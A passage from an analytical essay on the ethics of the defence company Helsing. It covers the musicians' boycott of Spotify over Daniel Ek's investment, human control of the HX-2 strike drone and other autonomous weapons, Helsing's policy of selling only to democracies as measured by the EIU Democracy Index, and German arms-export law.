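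Ek told the Financial Times that he expected criticism but was convinced the investment was right for Europe. Helsing responded that misinformation was spreading online. It said its technology was being used in Ukraine and no other war zone, and that European countries had it for deterrence and defence against Russia. Spotify stressed that it and Helsing were separate companies. Reil himself does not seem to have replied to the musicians.

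Helsing's statement addresses people who believed its drones were being used in Gaza, but not Deerhoof, who would object even if every drone went to Ukraine. The band had agreed to let people stream its songs, and found that this helped enrich Ek, who then invested in a weapons company. The link is loose, because Spotify itself does not fund Helsing and any one band adds very little to Ek's fortune. A German contributes more to the HX-2 by paying taxes than by streaming music, but taxpayers can vote on how the government spends their money, while the musicians had no say in how Ek invested his.

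The musicians' argument gives them a good reason to leave Spotify. It does not show that Ek was wrong to invest in Helsing unless making weapons for Ukraine is itself wrong, and on that question they add nothing to what pacifists had already said. Reil could hardly object to their leaving, since he wants to defend a society in which people may be who they want to be. Their departure does not seem to have hurt Helsing's finances, as many investors wanted to back the company a year later. Ek stepped down as Spotify's chief executive in January 2026 but stayed on as executive chairman, so he still connects the two companies.

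### Human responsibility for AI weapons

When a soldier shoots a civilian, a court can ask what he knew and who gave the order. In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that nobody can be held responsible when a machine chooses its own targets. The programmer could not foresee the choice, the commander did not make it, and nobody can punish a machine. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is wrong, because a just war requires that someone can answer for each death. Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz add in *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023) that systematic killing encourages people to see their targets as worth less and erodes the killers' moral judgement.

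Reil told WIRED in 2023 that Helsing made "the opposite" of autonomous weapons. That was a fair description at the time, because Helsing's software gave soldiers a clearer picture of the battlefield and left the decisions to them. But even then, a tired officer who had seen the software be right a hundred times might stop checking it, while remaining formally responsible.

Helsing then started making the weapons as well. Scherf told Ukrinform that integrating its software into older equipment was too slow for the people who needed it. The company had been exploring ways to make artillery more accurate, but its Ukrainian partners said they most needed a strike drone with a range of 40 to 100 kilometres that could work despite jamming. Reil gave another reason on 20VC, days after Helsing announced the HX-2 in December 2024. He said he and his partners had looked for a Western manufacturer that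 could build such drones in large numbers and found none.

Helsing's move from battlefield software to weapons was a bigger step morally than commercially. In 2022, an engineer working on the software could tell herself that other people would decide how to use the information, with weapons made by other companies. An engineer on the HX-2 writes the code that steers an explosive into a vehicle with people in it.

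The company's language changed too. Its announcement of the HX-2 promised a human "in or on the loop" for critical decisions, and Reil took the same position in 2025. A drone with a human in the loop cannot attack until a person approves, while a drone with a human on the loop can attack by itself as a person watches and can stop it. If the person is distracted or the radio link fails, only the second kind goes ahead with the attack.

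The HX-2 in Ukraine has a human in the loop for most of its flight. In July 2025, Brünjes described how this works. An operator picks the target and authorises the strike. If the drone loses contact before that, it returns to the last point where it had a signal and waits for a decision. If it loses contact near the target after the operator has authorised the strike, it can finish the attack alone. Helsing says the software can find the same target again with 99.9 per cent accuracy. If that figure is right and each of the 6,000 HX-2s that Helsing agreed to supply had to do this once, about six would attack the wrong target.

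Nobody can call off the drone in those last moments if a child runs into the road. The same is true of an artillery shell, which flies for longer and cannot detect what it is about to hit. Scherf makes this comparison when he calls traditional artillery "comparatively 'blind'". It is a reasonable defence of letting a drone finish an attack that a person has ordered, but not of using a drone that selects its own targets.

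Brünjes says Helsing could build such a drone but has decided against it. He told Ukrinform that the company was not giving Ukrainian forces that ability "at this time" because they were fighting on Ukrainian territory, and he told the journalists in Munich that he had seen targets close to kindergartens. He said the question would be different in a full-scale war with Russia or China, because democracies must not lose over ethical scruples. Under just war theory, however, children in Russia have the same protection as children in Ukraine. Reil also fears that democracies could lose, but he concludes that better technology lets them keep their ethical limits. He does not seem to have said whether he agrees with Brünjes about what should happen if it doesn't.

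Before the Bundestag's vote in February 2026, Scherf told *Der Spiegel*, "We do not build autonomous killer machines," and said that no machine in Helsing's system makes any decision, according to osna.fm's *Helsing Founder Demands Europe‑Only NATO Armaments for the Eastern Front*. Taken literally, the second claim is wrong. Ukrinform reports that in the Gripen trials the pilot switched on Centaur, and the software then made every decision about manoeuvring and engaging the target. Scherf may have meant only that a person authorises each real attack. *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year* (Höller, 2026) reports that this is true of the drones Germany is buying.

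Reil's description of 2023 no longer fits what Helsing makes. The company now advertises a combat aircraft for fully autonomous operations. Reil discussed the aircraft in an interview in February 2026, and Table.Media's *Helsing* (2026) gives 2029 as the year it is expected to be ready for service. Helsing's air-defence system is also autonomous, though that is easier to accept because it shoots at missiles and drones with nobody on board. The promise that a person will be responsible for attacks on people has not changed.

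That promise will be harder to keep as the number of drones grows. Helsing's Altra software is meant to let one operator control dozens of them. If thirty drones each find a target within the same minute, the operator has two seconds for each decision. She is still in the loop, but she may not have time to judge each target herself.

Benjamin Tallis, speaking for Helsing at a 2025 European conference on internet governance, argued that autonomous weapons merely extend the way armies already work, according to Digital Watch's *Pre 10*. Commanders have always given subordinates a task and let them carry it out. But a lieutenant who commits a war crime can go to prison. If software takes the lieutenant's place, either the commander or the manufacturer has to answer for what it does, and Helsing would need to say which. At the session where Tallis spoke, Austria's ambassador called for a binding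 treaty by 2026.

Reil made his most interesting argument on 20VC, where he predicted that drones would make large parts of the battlefield no-go zones for people and suggested that sending soldiers there to face massed autonomous systems would itself be unethical. A government does owe its soldiers protection from that danger, but it could protect them by using drones that people steer from a distance, which need no autonomy until the enemy jams the signal. Reil's argument is therefore strongest where a person can no longer supervise the weapon. It also covers the risk to only one side. Marischka notes that people are still dying under these drones, and quotes a Ukrainian soldier who found the war "strangely personal" once a drone with a pilot dozens of kilometres away could follow him.

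### Public opinion

Reil believes the public has come round to his view. According to Video Highlight's *Torsten Reil, Helsing Founder*, another machine-written summary of his 20VC interview, he said that polls showed broad support for higher defence spending, and he doubted that politicians had the courage to act on it. He is right about public support in Germany, where the armed forces' research centre has found a majority for a larger defence budget in its yearly survey since 2022. Attitudes in industry are changing as well. Namik Sarikaya, a Volkswagen employee and trade unionist who opposes the carmaker's plans to enter the arms industry, admitted to the newspaper taz in July 2026 that many of his colleagues support them.

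People who support the budget may still oppose some of what Reil wants to do with it. Käßmann and Wecker note that almost half of Germans opposed sending more weapons to conflict zones when their book came out, and someone may want a stronger army at home without wanting drones that choose their own targets. A poll also couldn't settle whether the work is right. Most Germans changed their minds about arms within a few months of February 2022, but the job of an engineer who had been building missiles in Bavaria since 2015 stayed the same.

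## Selling only to democracies

Much of Reil's case depends on who ends up with the weapons. An engineer may agree that Europe needs strike drones and still refuse to build them for a government that would use them against its own citizens or its neighbours. Helsing addresses this concern with a policy of selling only to democratic states.

Helsing puts this less bluntly on its ethics page, where it writes of "determining the democracies we work with" and of "quantitative and qualitative guidelines" for assessing countries it might sell to. Reil gave a fuller account on 20VC.

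### How Helsing chooses its customers

Helsing starts with the Democracy Index, in which the Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU), a research company in the same group as The Economist, scores countries from 0 to 10 each year. Helsing considers countries near the top acceptable, but not those near the bottom. Reil named North Korea and China as clear cases for refusal, according to Video Highlight.

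For the difficult countries in the middle, Reil said that Helsing also considers changes of government, membership of democratic alliances and the effect a sale could have on democracies, according to Recall's summary. Contrary Research describes the index as the company's early method and says it did not account for the grey zone between democracies and other states, or for the moral standards a country holds itself to.

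Helsing employees discuss hard cases in ethics workshops. Reil said he wanted everyone to understand the reasons for a decision, including those who disagreed with it. The workshops also cover what Helsing builds, and he cited the software for strike drones as a recent hard case. An engineer at Helsing can argue against a customer before the company signs a contract, whereas Google's staff were protesting against an existing one. The founders make the final decision, and an engineer who disagrees with it has the same choice Turner had at DeepMind, to accept it or leave.

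Reil also mentioned an ethics council at the Bloomberg Tech Summit in London in October 2025. Helsing's ethics page does not describe one, so outsiders cannot tell who sits on it or whether it can stop a sale.

Helsing has not published its criteria, any minimum score or the name of any country it has turned down. It says its ethics processes must be "transparent and standardised" and provide accountability "both at the time and historically". That may be true inside the company, but outsiders cannot tell whether the rule has lost Helsing several large contracts or none.

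### What the index measures

EIU scores 167 countries and territories in five categories: electoral process and pluralism, the functioning of government, political participation, political culture and civil liberties. The average of the five scores is the overall score, which puts each country in one of four classes. The class boundaries come from The Common Sense's *Global Democracy Slide Pauses in 2025* (2026), and the examples from the latest edition of the index, EIU's *Democracy Index 2025* (2026).

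| Class | Overall score | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Full democracy | Above 8 | Sweden (9.35), Canada (9.08) |
| Flawed democracy | 6 to 8 | United States (7.65), India (6.96), Romania (6.11) |
| Hybrid regime | 4 to 6 | Georgia (4.36), Moldova, Ukraine |
| Authoritarian regime | Below 4 | Kazakhstan (2.91), Pakistan (2.44) |

Democracy Without Borders now counts 80 countries as full or flawed democracies and 87 as neither. Selling only to those 80 could cost a weapons company like Helsing a lot of money, because it would exclude the Gulf monarchies, which are among the world's largest arms importers.

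A sharp line at 6 would also produce odd results. In the 2024 edition Moldova scored 6.04 and Romania 5.99, as Reinvantage's *Counting votes, missing values* (2026) points out, so only Moldova of the two counted as a democracy. EIU had marked Romania down after the country cancelled a presidential election. In the 2025 edition the two countries swapped classes. A company that followed the index mechanically would have had to refuse to sell to Romania, a NATO member on Ukraine's border, for one year. Reil's further factors, especially alliance membership, are a sensible way to avoid this.

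The choice of index matters too. Reinvantage notes that Estonia ranks second in the world in one democracy index, joint 12th in another and joint 21st in the EIU's. Nobody would refuse to arm Estonia over those results, but a similar disagreement about a country near the cutoff could decide whether it gets weapons.

A more serious limitation is that EIU scores how a state governs its own people, not how it treats foreigners in a war. The scores do cover some things a weapons company should care about, such as civilian control of the army. EIU marked Colombia down in 2025 partly because a general became defence minister. But a country can also lose points for reasons that have little to do with weapons. EIU's *Democracy Index 2024* (2025) gave Hungary 8.75 for its electoral process but only 4.44 for political participation.

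### Ukraine

Ukraine is Helsing's best-known customer and would fail a strict version of the rule. Bereziuk reports in *Only 6.6% of humanity lives in full democracy* that the country scored 5.06 in 2023 and slipped to 92nd place the following year. EIU reports a significant fall in 2025 and still classes it as a hybrid regime. The war explains part of this. Ukrainian law forbids elections under martial law, so the country postponed those due in 2023 and 2024. But EIU already classed Ukraine as a hybrid regime before the full-scale invasion.

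Helsing does not seem to have explained how Ukraine meets its guidelines. The closest to a justification comes from Antoine Bordes, its chief scientist, who spoke to engineering students near Paris in June 2026. École Polytechnique's *The use of AI in the military must serve to defend our European democratic values* (2026) quotes him as saying that Helsing was proud to "help Ukraine defend its freedoms with our drones". Reil's account of the company's purpose also supports the sale. "We want to make Europe safer," he has said, and Ukraine is fighting the army he fears will attack Europe next.

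These are good reasons to arm Ukraine, but they concern what the weapons protect, whereas the rule concerns who buys them. The company's motto, which Ukrinform gives as "Protecting our democracies", is also about protection. Selling only to democracies usually serves that aim, but in Ukraine's case the two conflicted, and Helsing put protection first. Applying the rule strictly would have been perverse, since it would have penalised Ukraine for suspending elections because of the invasion.

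Protecting democracies can justify arming dictatorships as well as Ukraine. In 1941 Britain and the United States began sending tanks and aircraft to Stalin's Soviet Union because it was fighting Nazi Germany. This helped to protect democracies, even though Stalin was a dictator who had killed enormous numbers of his own people. Helsing therefore needs some further reason to accept Ukraine and refuse a dictatorship that would help protect democracies.

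One possible reason is that Ukraine is trying to become more democratic. The Human Rights Foundation, an American campaign group, views the country more favourably than EIU does, and its *Tyranny Tracker* (2026) credits Ukraine with having "narrowly persisted in its democratic efforts" during the war. Reil could also point out that Germany, a full democracy, bought the 4,000 HF-1 drones. That would be a weak defence, because a democracy can buy weapons for a dictator. He does not seem to have used either argument.

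### Hungary, Poland and Israel

WIRED raised Hungary and Poland in 2023 and got no answer. Both countries belong to the EU and NATO, and at the time their nationalist governments were in dispute with the EU over the independence of their courts.

Hungary is the harder of the two. It scored 6.51 in the 2024 edition, well within the range for a flawed democracy. HRF calls it a hybrid regime, in which the ruling party entrenched itself by capturing institutions and giving itself unfair advantages in election campaigns. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, ranks countries by how representative their governments are. Its *Annex A. Rankings* (2025) puts Hungary 82nd and Ukraine 92nd, but the margins of error overlap, so the two may be about level. If Helsing used that ranking, it would have trouble explaining why one country was an obvious customer and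 the other a special case.

Those assessments predate Hungary's election of April 2026. EIU expected that a government led by the opposition party Tisza would repair relations with the EU and tackle cronyism. Reil lists changes of government among his factors, so an election could turn Hungary from a doubtful customer into an acceptable one. Another election four years later could reverse that, and the army would still have whatever Helsing had sold it.

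Poland now looks like an easier case. *Democracy index*, a page on the personal website Don's Notes, lists an older score of 7.04 for Poland, and the government that had quarrelled with the EU lost power at the end of 2023. A year later, Reil praised Poland on 20VC for raising its defence budget. He did not call it a customer, but it is hard to see how Helsing's drones could stop a land invasion of Europe if Poland could not have any.

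Israel came up in the same interview. Opinion had moved from support for Israel after the attacks of October 2023 to a backlash over Gaza, and Stebbings suggested that a worthy customer could become an unworthy one. According to Video Highlight, Reil replied that calling a conflict complex can sound like a cop-out but that such conflicts really are complicated. He added that a defence company has to work through the complications itself and cannot rely only on "static export laws".

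Reil does not seem to have said whether Helsing would sell to Israel. The index would not rule it out, because EIU classed Israel as a flawed democracy in the 2024 edition and still recognises no other democracy in the Middle East and North Africa. Anyone who thinks Helsing should refuse Israel because of Gaza therefore has to object to its conduct in war. Reil's answer allows for that objection, but he did not indicate how much such conduct matters or what conduct would rule out a sale.

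### Is a democratic buyer enough?

Defence companies have good reasons to prefer democratic customers. In a democracy, voters can remove a government that misuses its weapons, journalists can expose what it did, and courts can punish those responsible. Democracies also rarely go to war with each other. A company that sells to an elected government can also say that it leaves decisions about war to people with some right to make them.

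Regime type may matter even more for AI weapons. Armies usually promise that a person will approve each attack, but that safeguard is weaker if the person cannot safely refuse an order. An officer who declines to approve an unlawful strike may lose a promotion in a democracy but may disappear in a dictatorship. On this view, the same drone is more dangerous in a dictatorship's army, even if both armies require human approval.

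But autonomy weakens one of the safeguards that make democracies better customers. A government that wants to use force unlawfully needs thousands of soldiers to go along with it, and some may refuse. If one operator can control dozens of drones, the government needs far fewer willing people. Leaders of a democracy who turned against its constitution would then meet less resistance from the army.

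Democracies also fight unjust wars. The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003 without UN Security Council authorisation, and many international lawyers consider the invasion illegal. Voters in both countries then re-elected the leaders who had ordered it. Iraqis had no vote in either election, and under just war theory, being elected does not justify a government's aggression. A rule of selling only to democracies would have allowed a company to sell weapons to either government in 2002.

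Two democracies can be on opposite sides of a dispute. EIU attributes Denmark's rise to third place in its democracy index partly to the Danish government's handling of a stand-off with the United States over Greenland. A rule of selling only to democracies would let Helsing supply both countries. Helsing's aim of making Europe safer is a clearer guide to which side it should supply.

The opposite problem arises when a dictatorship is attacked. In *Arming the Outlaws*, the political philosopher James Christensen considers the argument that even oppressive states can have legitimate security interests, because weapons that keep out an invader may benefit their citizens. The same weapons can also help the government oppress those citizens. If a neighbour fired cruise missiles at an authoritarian state's capital, its residents would have as much right not to be killed as people in Kyiv, but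 the democracies-only rule would leave them without Helsing's help.

The risk of selling to a country that isn't a democracy depends partly on the weapon. An interceptor that can only shoot down other missiles is of little use against demonstrators, but software that finds and tracks people from the air would be very useful to a secret police force. Helsing makes both interceptors and targeting software. A more exact rule might allow some interceptor sales to countries that could never buy the software, but every exception would give a company under pressure to grow another reason to make more. The best argument for Helsing's rule may be that a simple rule is easier to keep.

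### German export law

A German company already needs the federal government's permission to export weapons of war. Under common EU rules adopted in 2008, ministers must consider eight criteria, including the buyer's respect for human rights, the effect on regional peace and the risk that the buyer will pass the weapons on. Germany's own guidelines generally don't restrict exports to EU and NATO countries. They are much stricter about other states, but allow exceptions for special foreign-policy or security interests. The government needed such an exception to arm Ukraine, as Helsing did.

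Germany's export rules do not require the buyer to be a democracy. In 2021 Germany approved more arms exports to Egypt, an authoritarian state, than to any other country. The guidelines favour Turkey because it is a NATO member, but the EIU classes it as a hybrid regime. Reil is right that a company with his stated principles cannot simply sell whatever the law allows.

Companies can also structure their business to avoid export law. Ohne Rüstung Leben's *Kritik an Rheinmetall, Hensoldt & Co* (2025), a briefing by a German campaign group, accuses Rheinmetall of building up "home markets" in countries such as South Africa and Hungary so that it can export without German permission. A South African joint venture supplied complete munitions factories to Saudi Arabia and Egypt. The group reports that Rheinmetall's head, Armin Papperger, told shareholders that non-democracies made up "only" five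 to ten per cent of its business. If Helsing applies its rule to all its subsidiaries, it is promising considerably more than Rheinmetall does.

The law has other advantages. A company that exports weapons without a licence commits a crime, and the government reports its approvals to parliament. Helsing's founders can change their rule whenever they like, as Google did with its pledge on weapons, and people outside the company might not know. Bordes told the students that Helsing trusts France, Germany, Britain "and their allies", while reserving the right to choose among them. Those allies include Turkey, so the phrase is much looser than "democracies", although he was answering a question from the audience and may not have meant it as a definition.

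Helsing has not yet had to test the rule very hard in public. *Gundbert Scherf*, a 2026 speaker profile from the Copenhagen Democracy Summit, lists Ukraine and NATO countries as the places where armed forces use Helsing's technology. A large offer from a rich authoritarian state would be a better test, but Helsing has not announced refusing one.

### Control after the sale

A country can stop being a democracy while it still has the weapons it bought. Thailand received its first Gripen fighters from Saab in 2011, when EIU classed it as a flawed democracy. Its army seized power three years later and kept the aircraft. Countries in the middle of EIU's index, where Helsing has to use its judgement, are a particular risk. According to EIU, thirteen countries have fallen from hybrid to authoritarian since the index began in 2006, and only seven that started as authoritarian have risen to hybrid.

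If a customer turned authoritarian, strike drones would be less of a problem than fighters, because an army uses them up. Helsing could also stop sending the updates that keep the drones ahead of enemy jamming, though they would probably still work against civilians, who have no jammers. Reil does not seem to have said what Helsing would do.

Any such control over a customer would also conflict with his demand for "homegrown systems that we control". A government does not fully control a weapon if a company in Munich can let it go out of date. Germany seems to have noticed this. *Helsing lands Germany's €580M combat-cloud contract* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that Germany planned to pay Helsing to write the software connecting its future combat aircraft. In November the company gave the procurement office the first release of the mission software for Germany's uncrewed combat aircraft as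 source code, which programmers can read and change. The state owns it, according to Großwald's *Helsing Hands BAAINBw the MissionOSBw Source Code* (2026). That is good for German sovereignty, but a future government could keep developing the software without Helsing, whatever the founders thought of that government.

Exports by Helsing's partners raise a similar difficulty. Reil told Stebbings about the company's work with Saab on electronic warfare for the Eurofighter, which Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain build together. Saudi Arabia and Qatar already fly Eurofighters. The upgrade is for German aircraft, and there is no public evidence that any exported aircraft carries Helsing's software. If a partner wanted to sell an aircraft with that software, the governments that build the Eurofighter could object, as Germany did for years to a British sale to Saudi Arabia before giving way in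 January 2024. Helsing could object only if its contract gave it that right, and it does not seem to have said whether its contracts include one.
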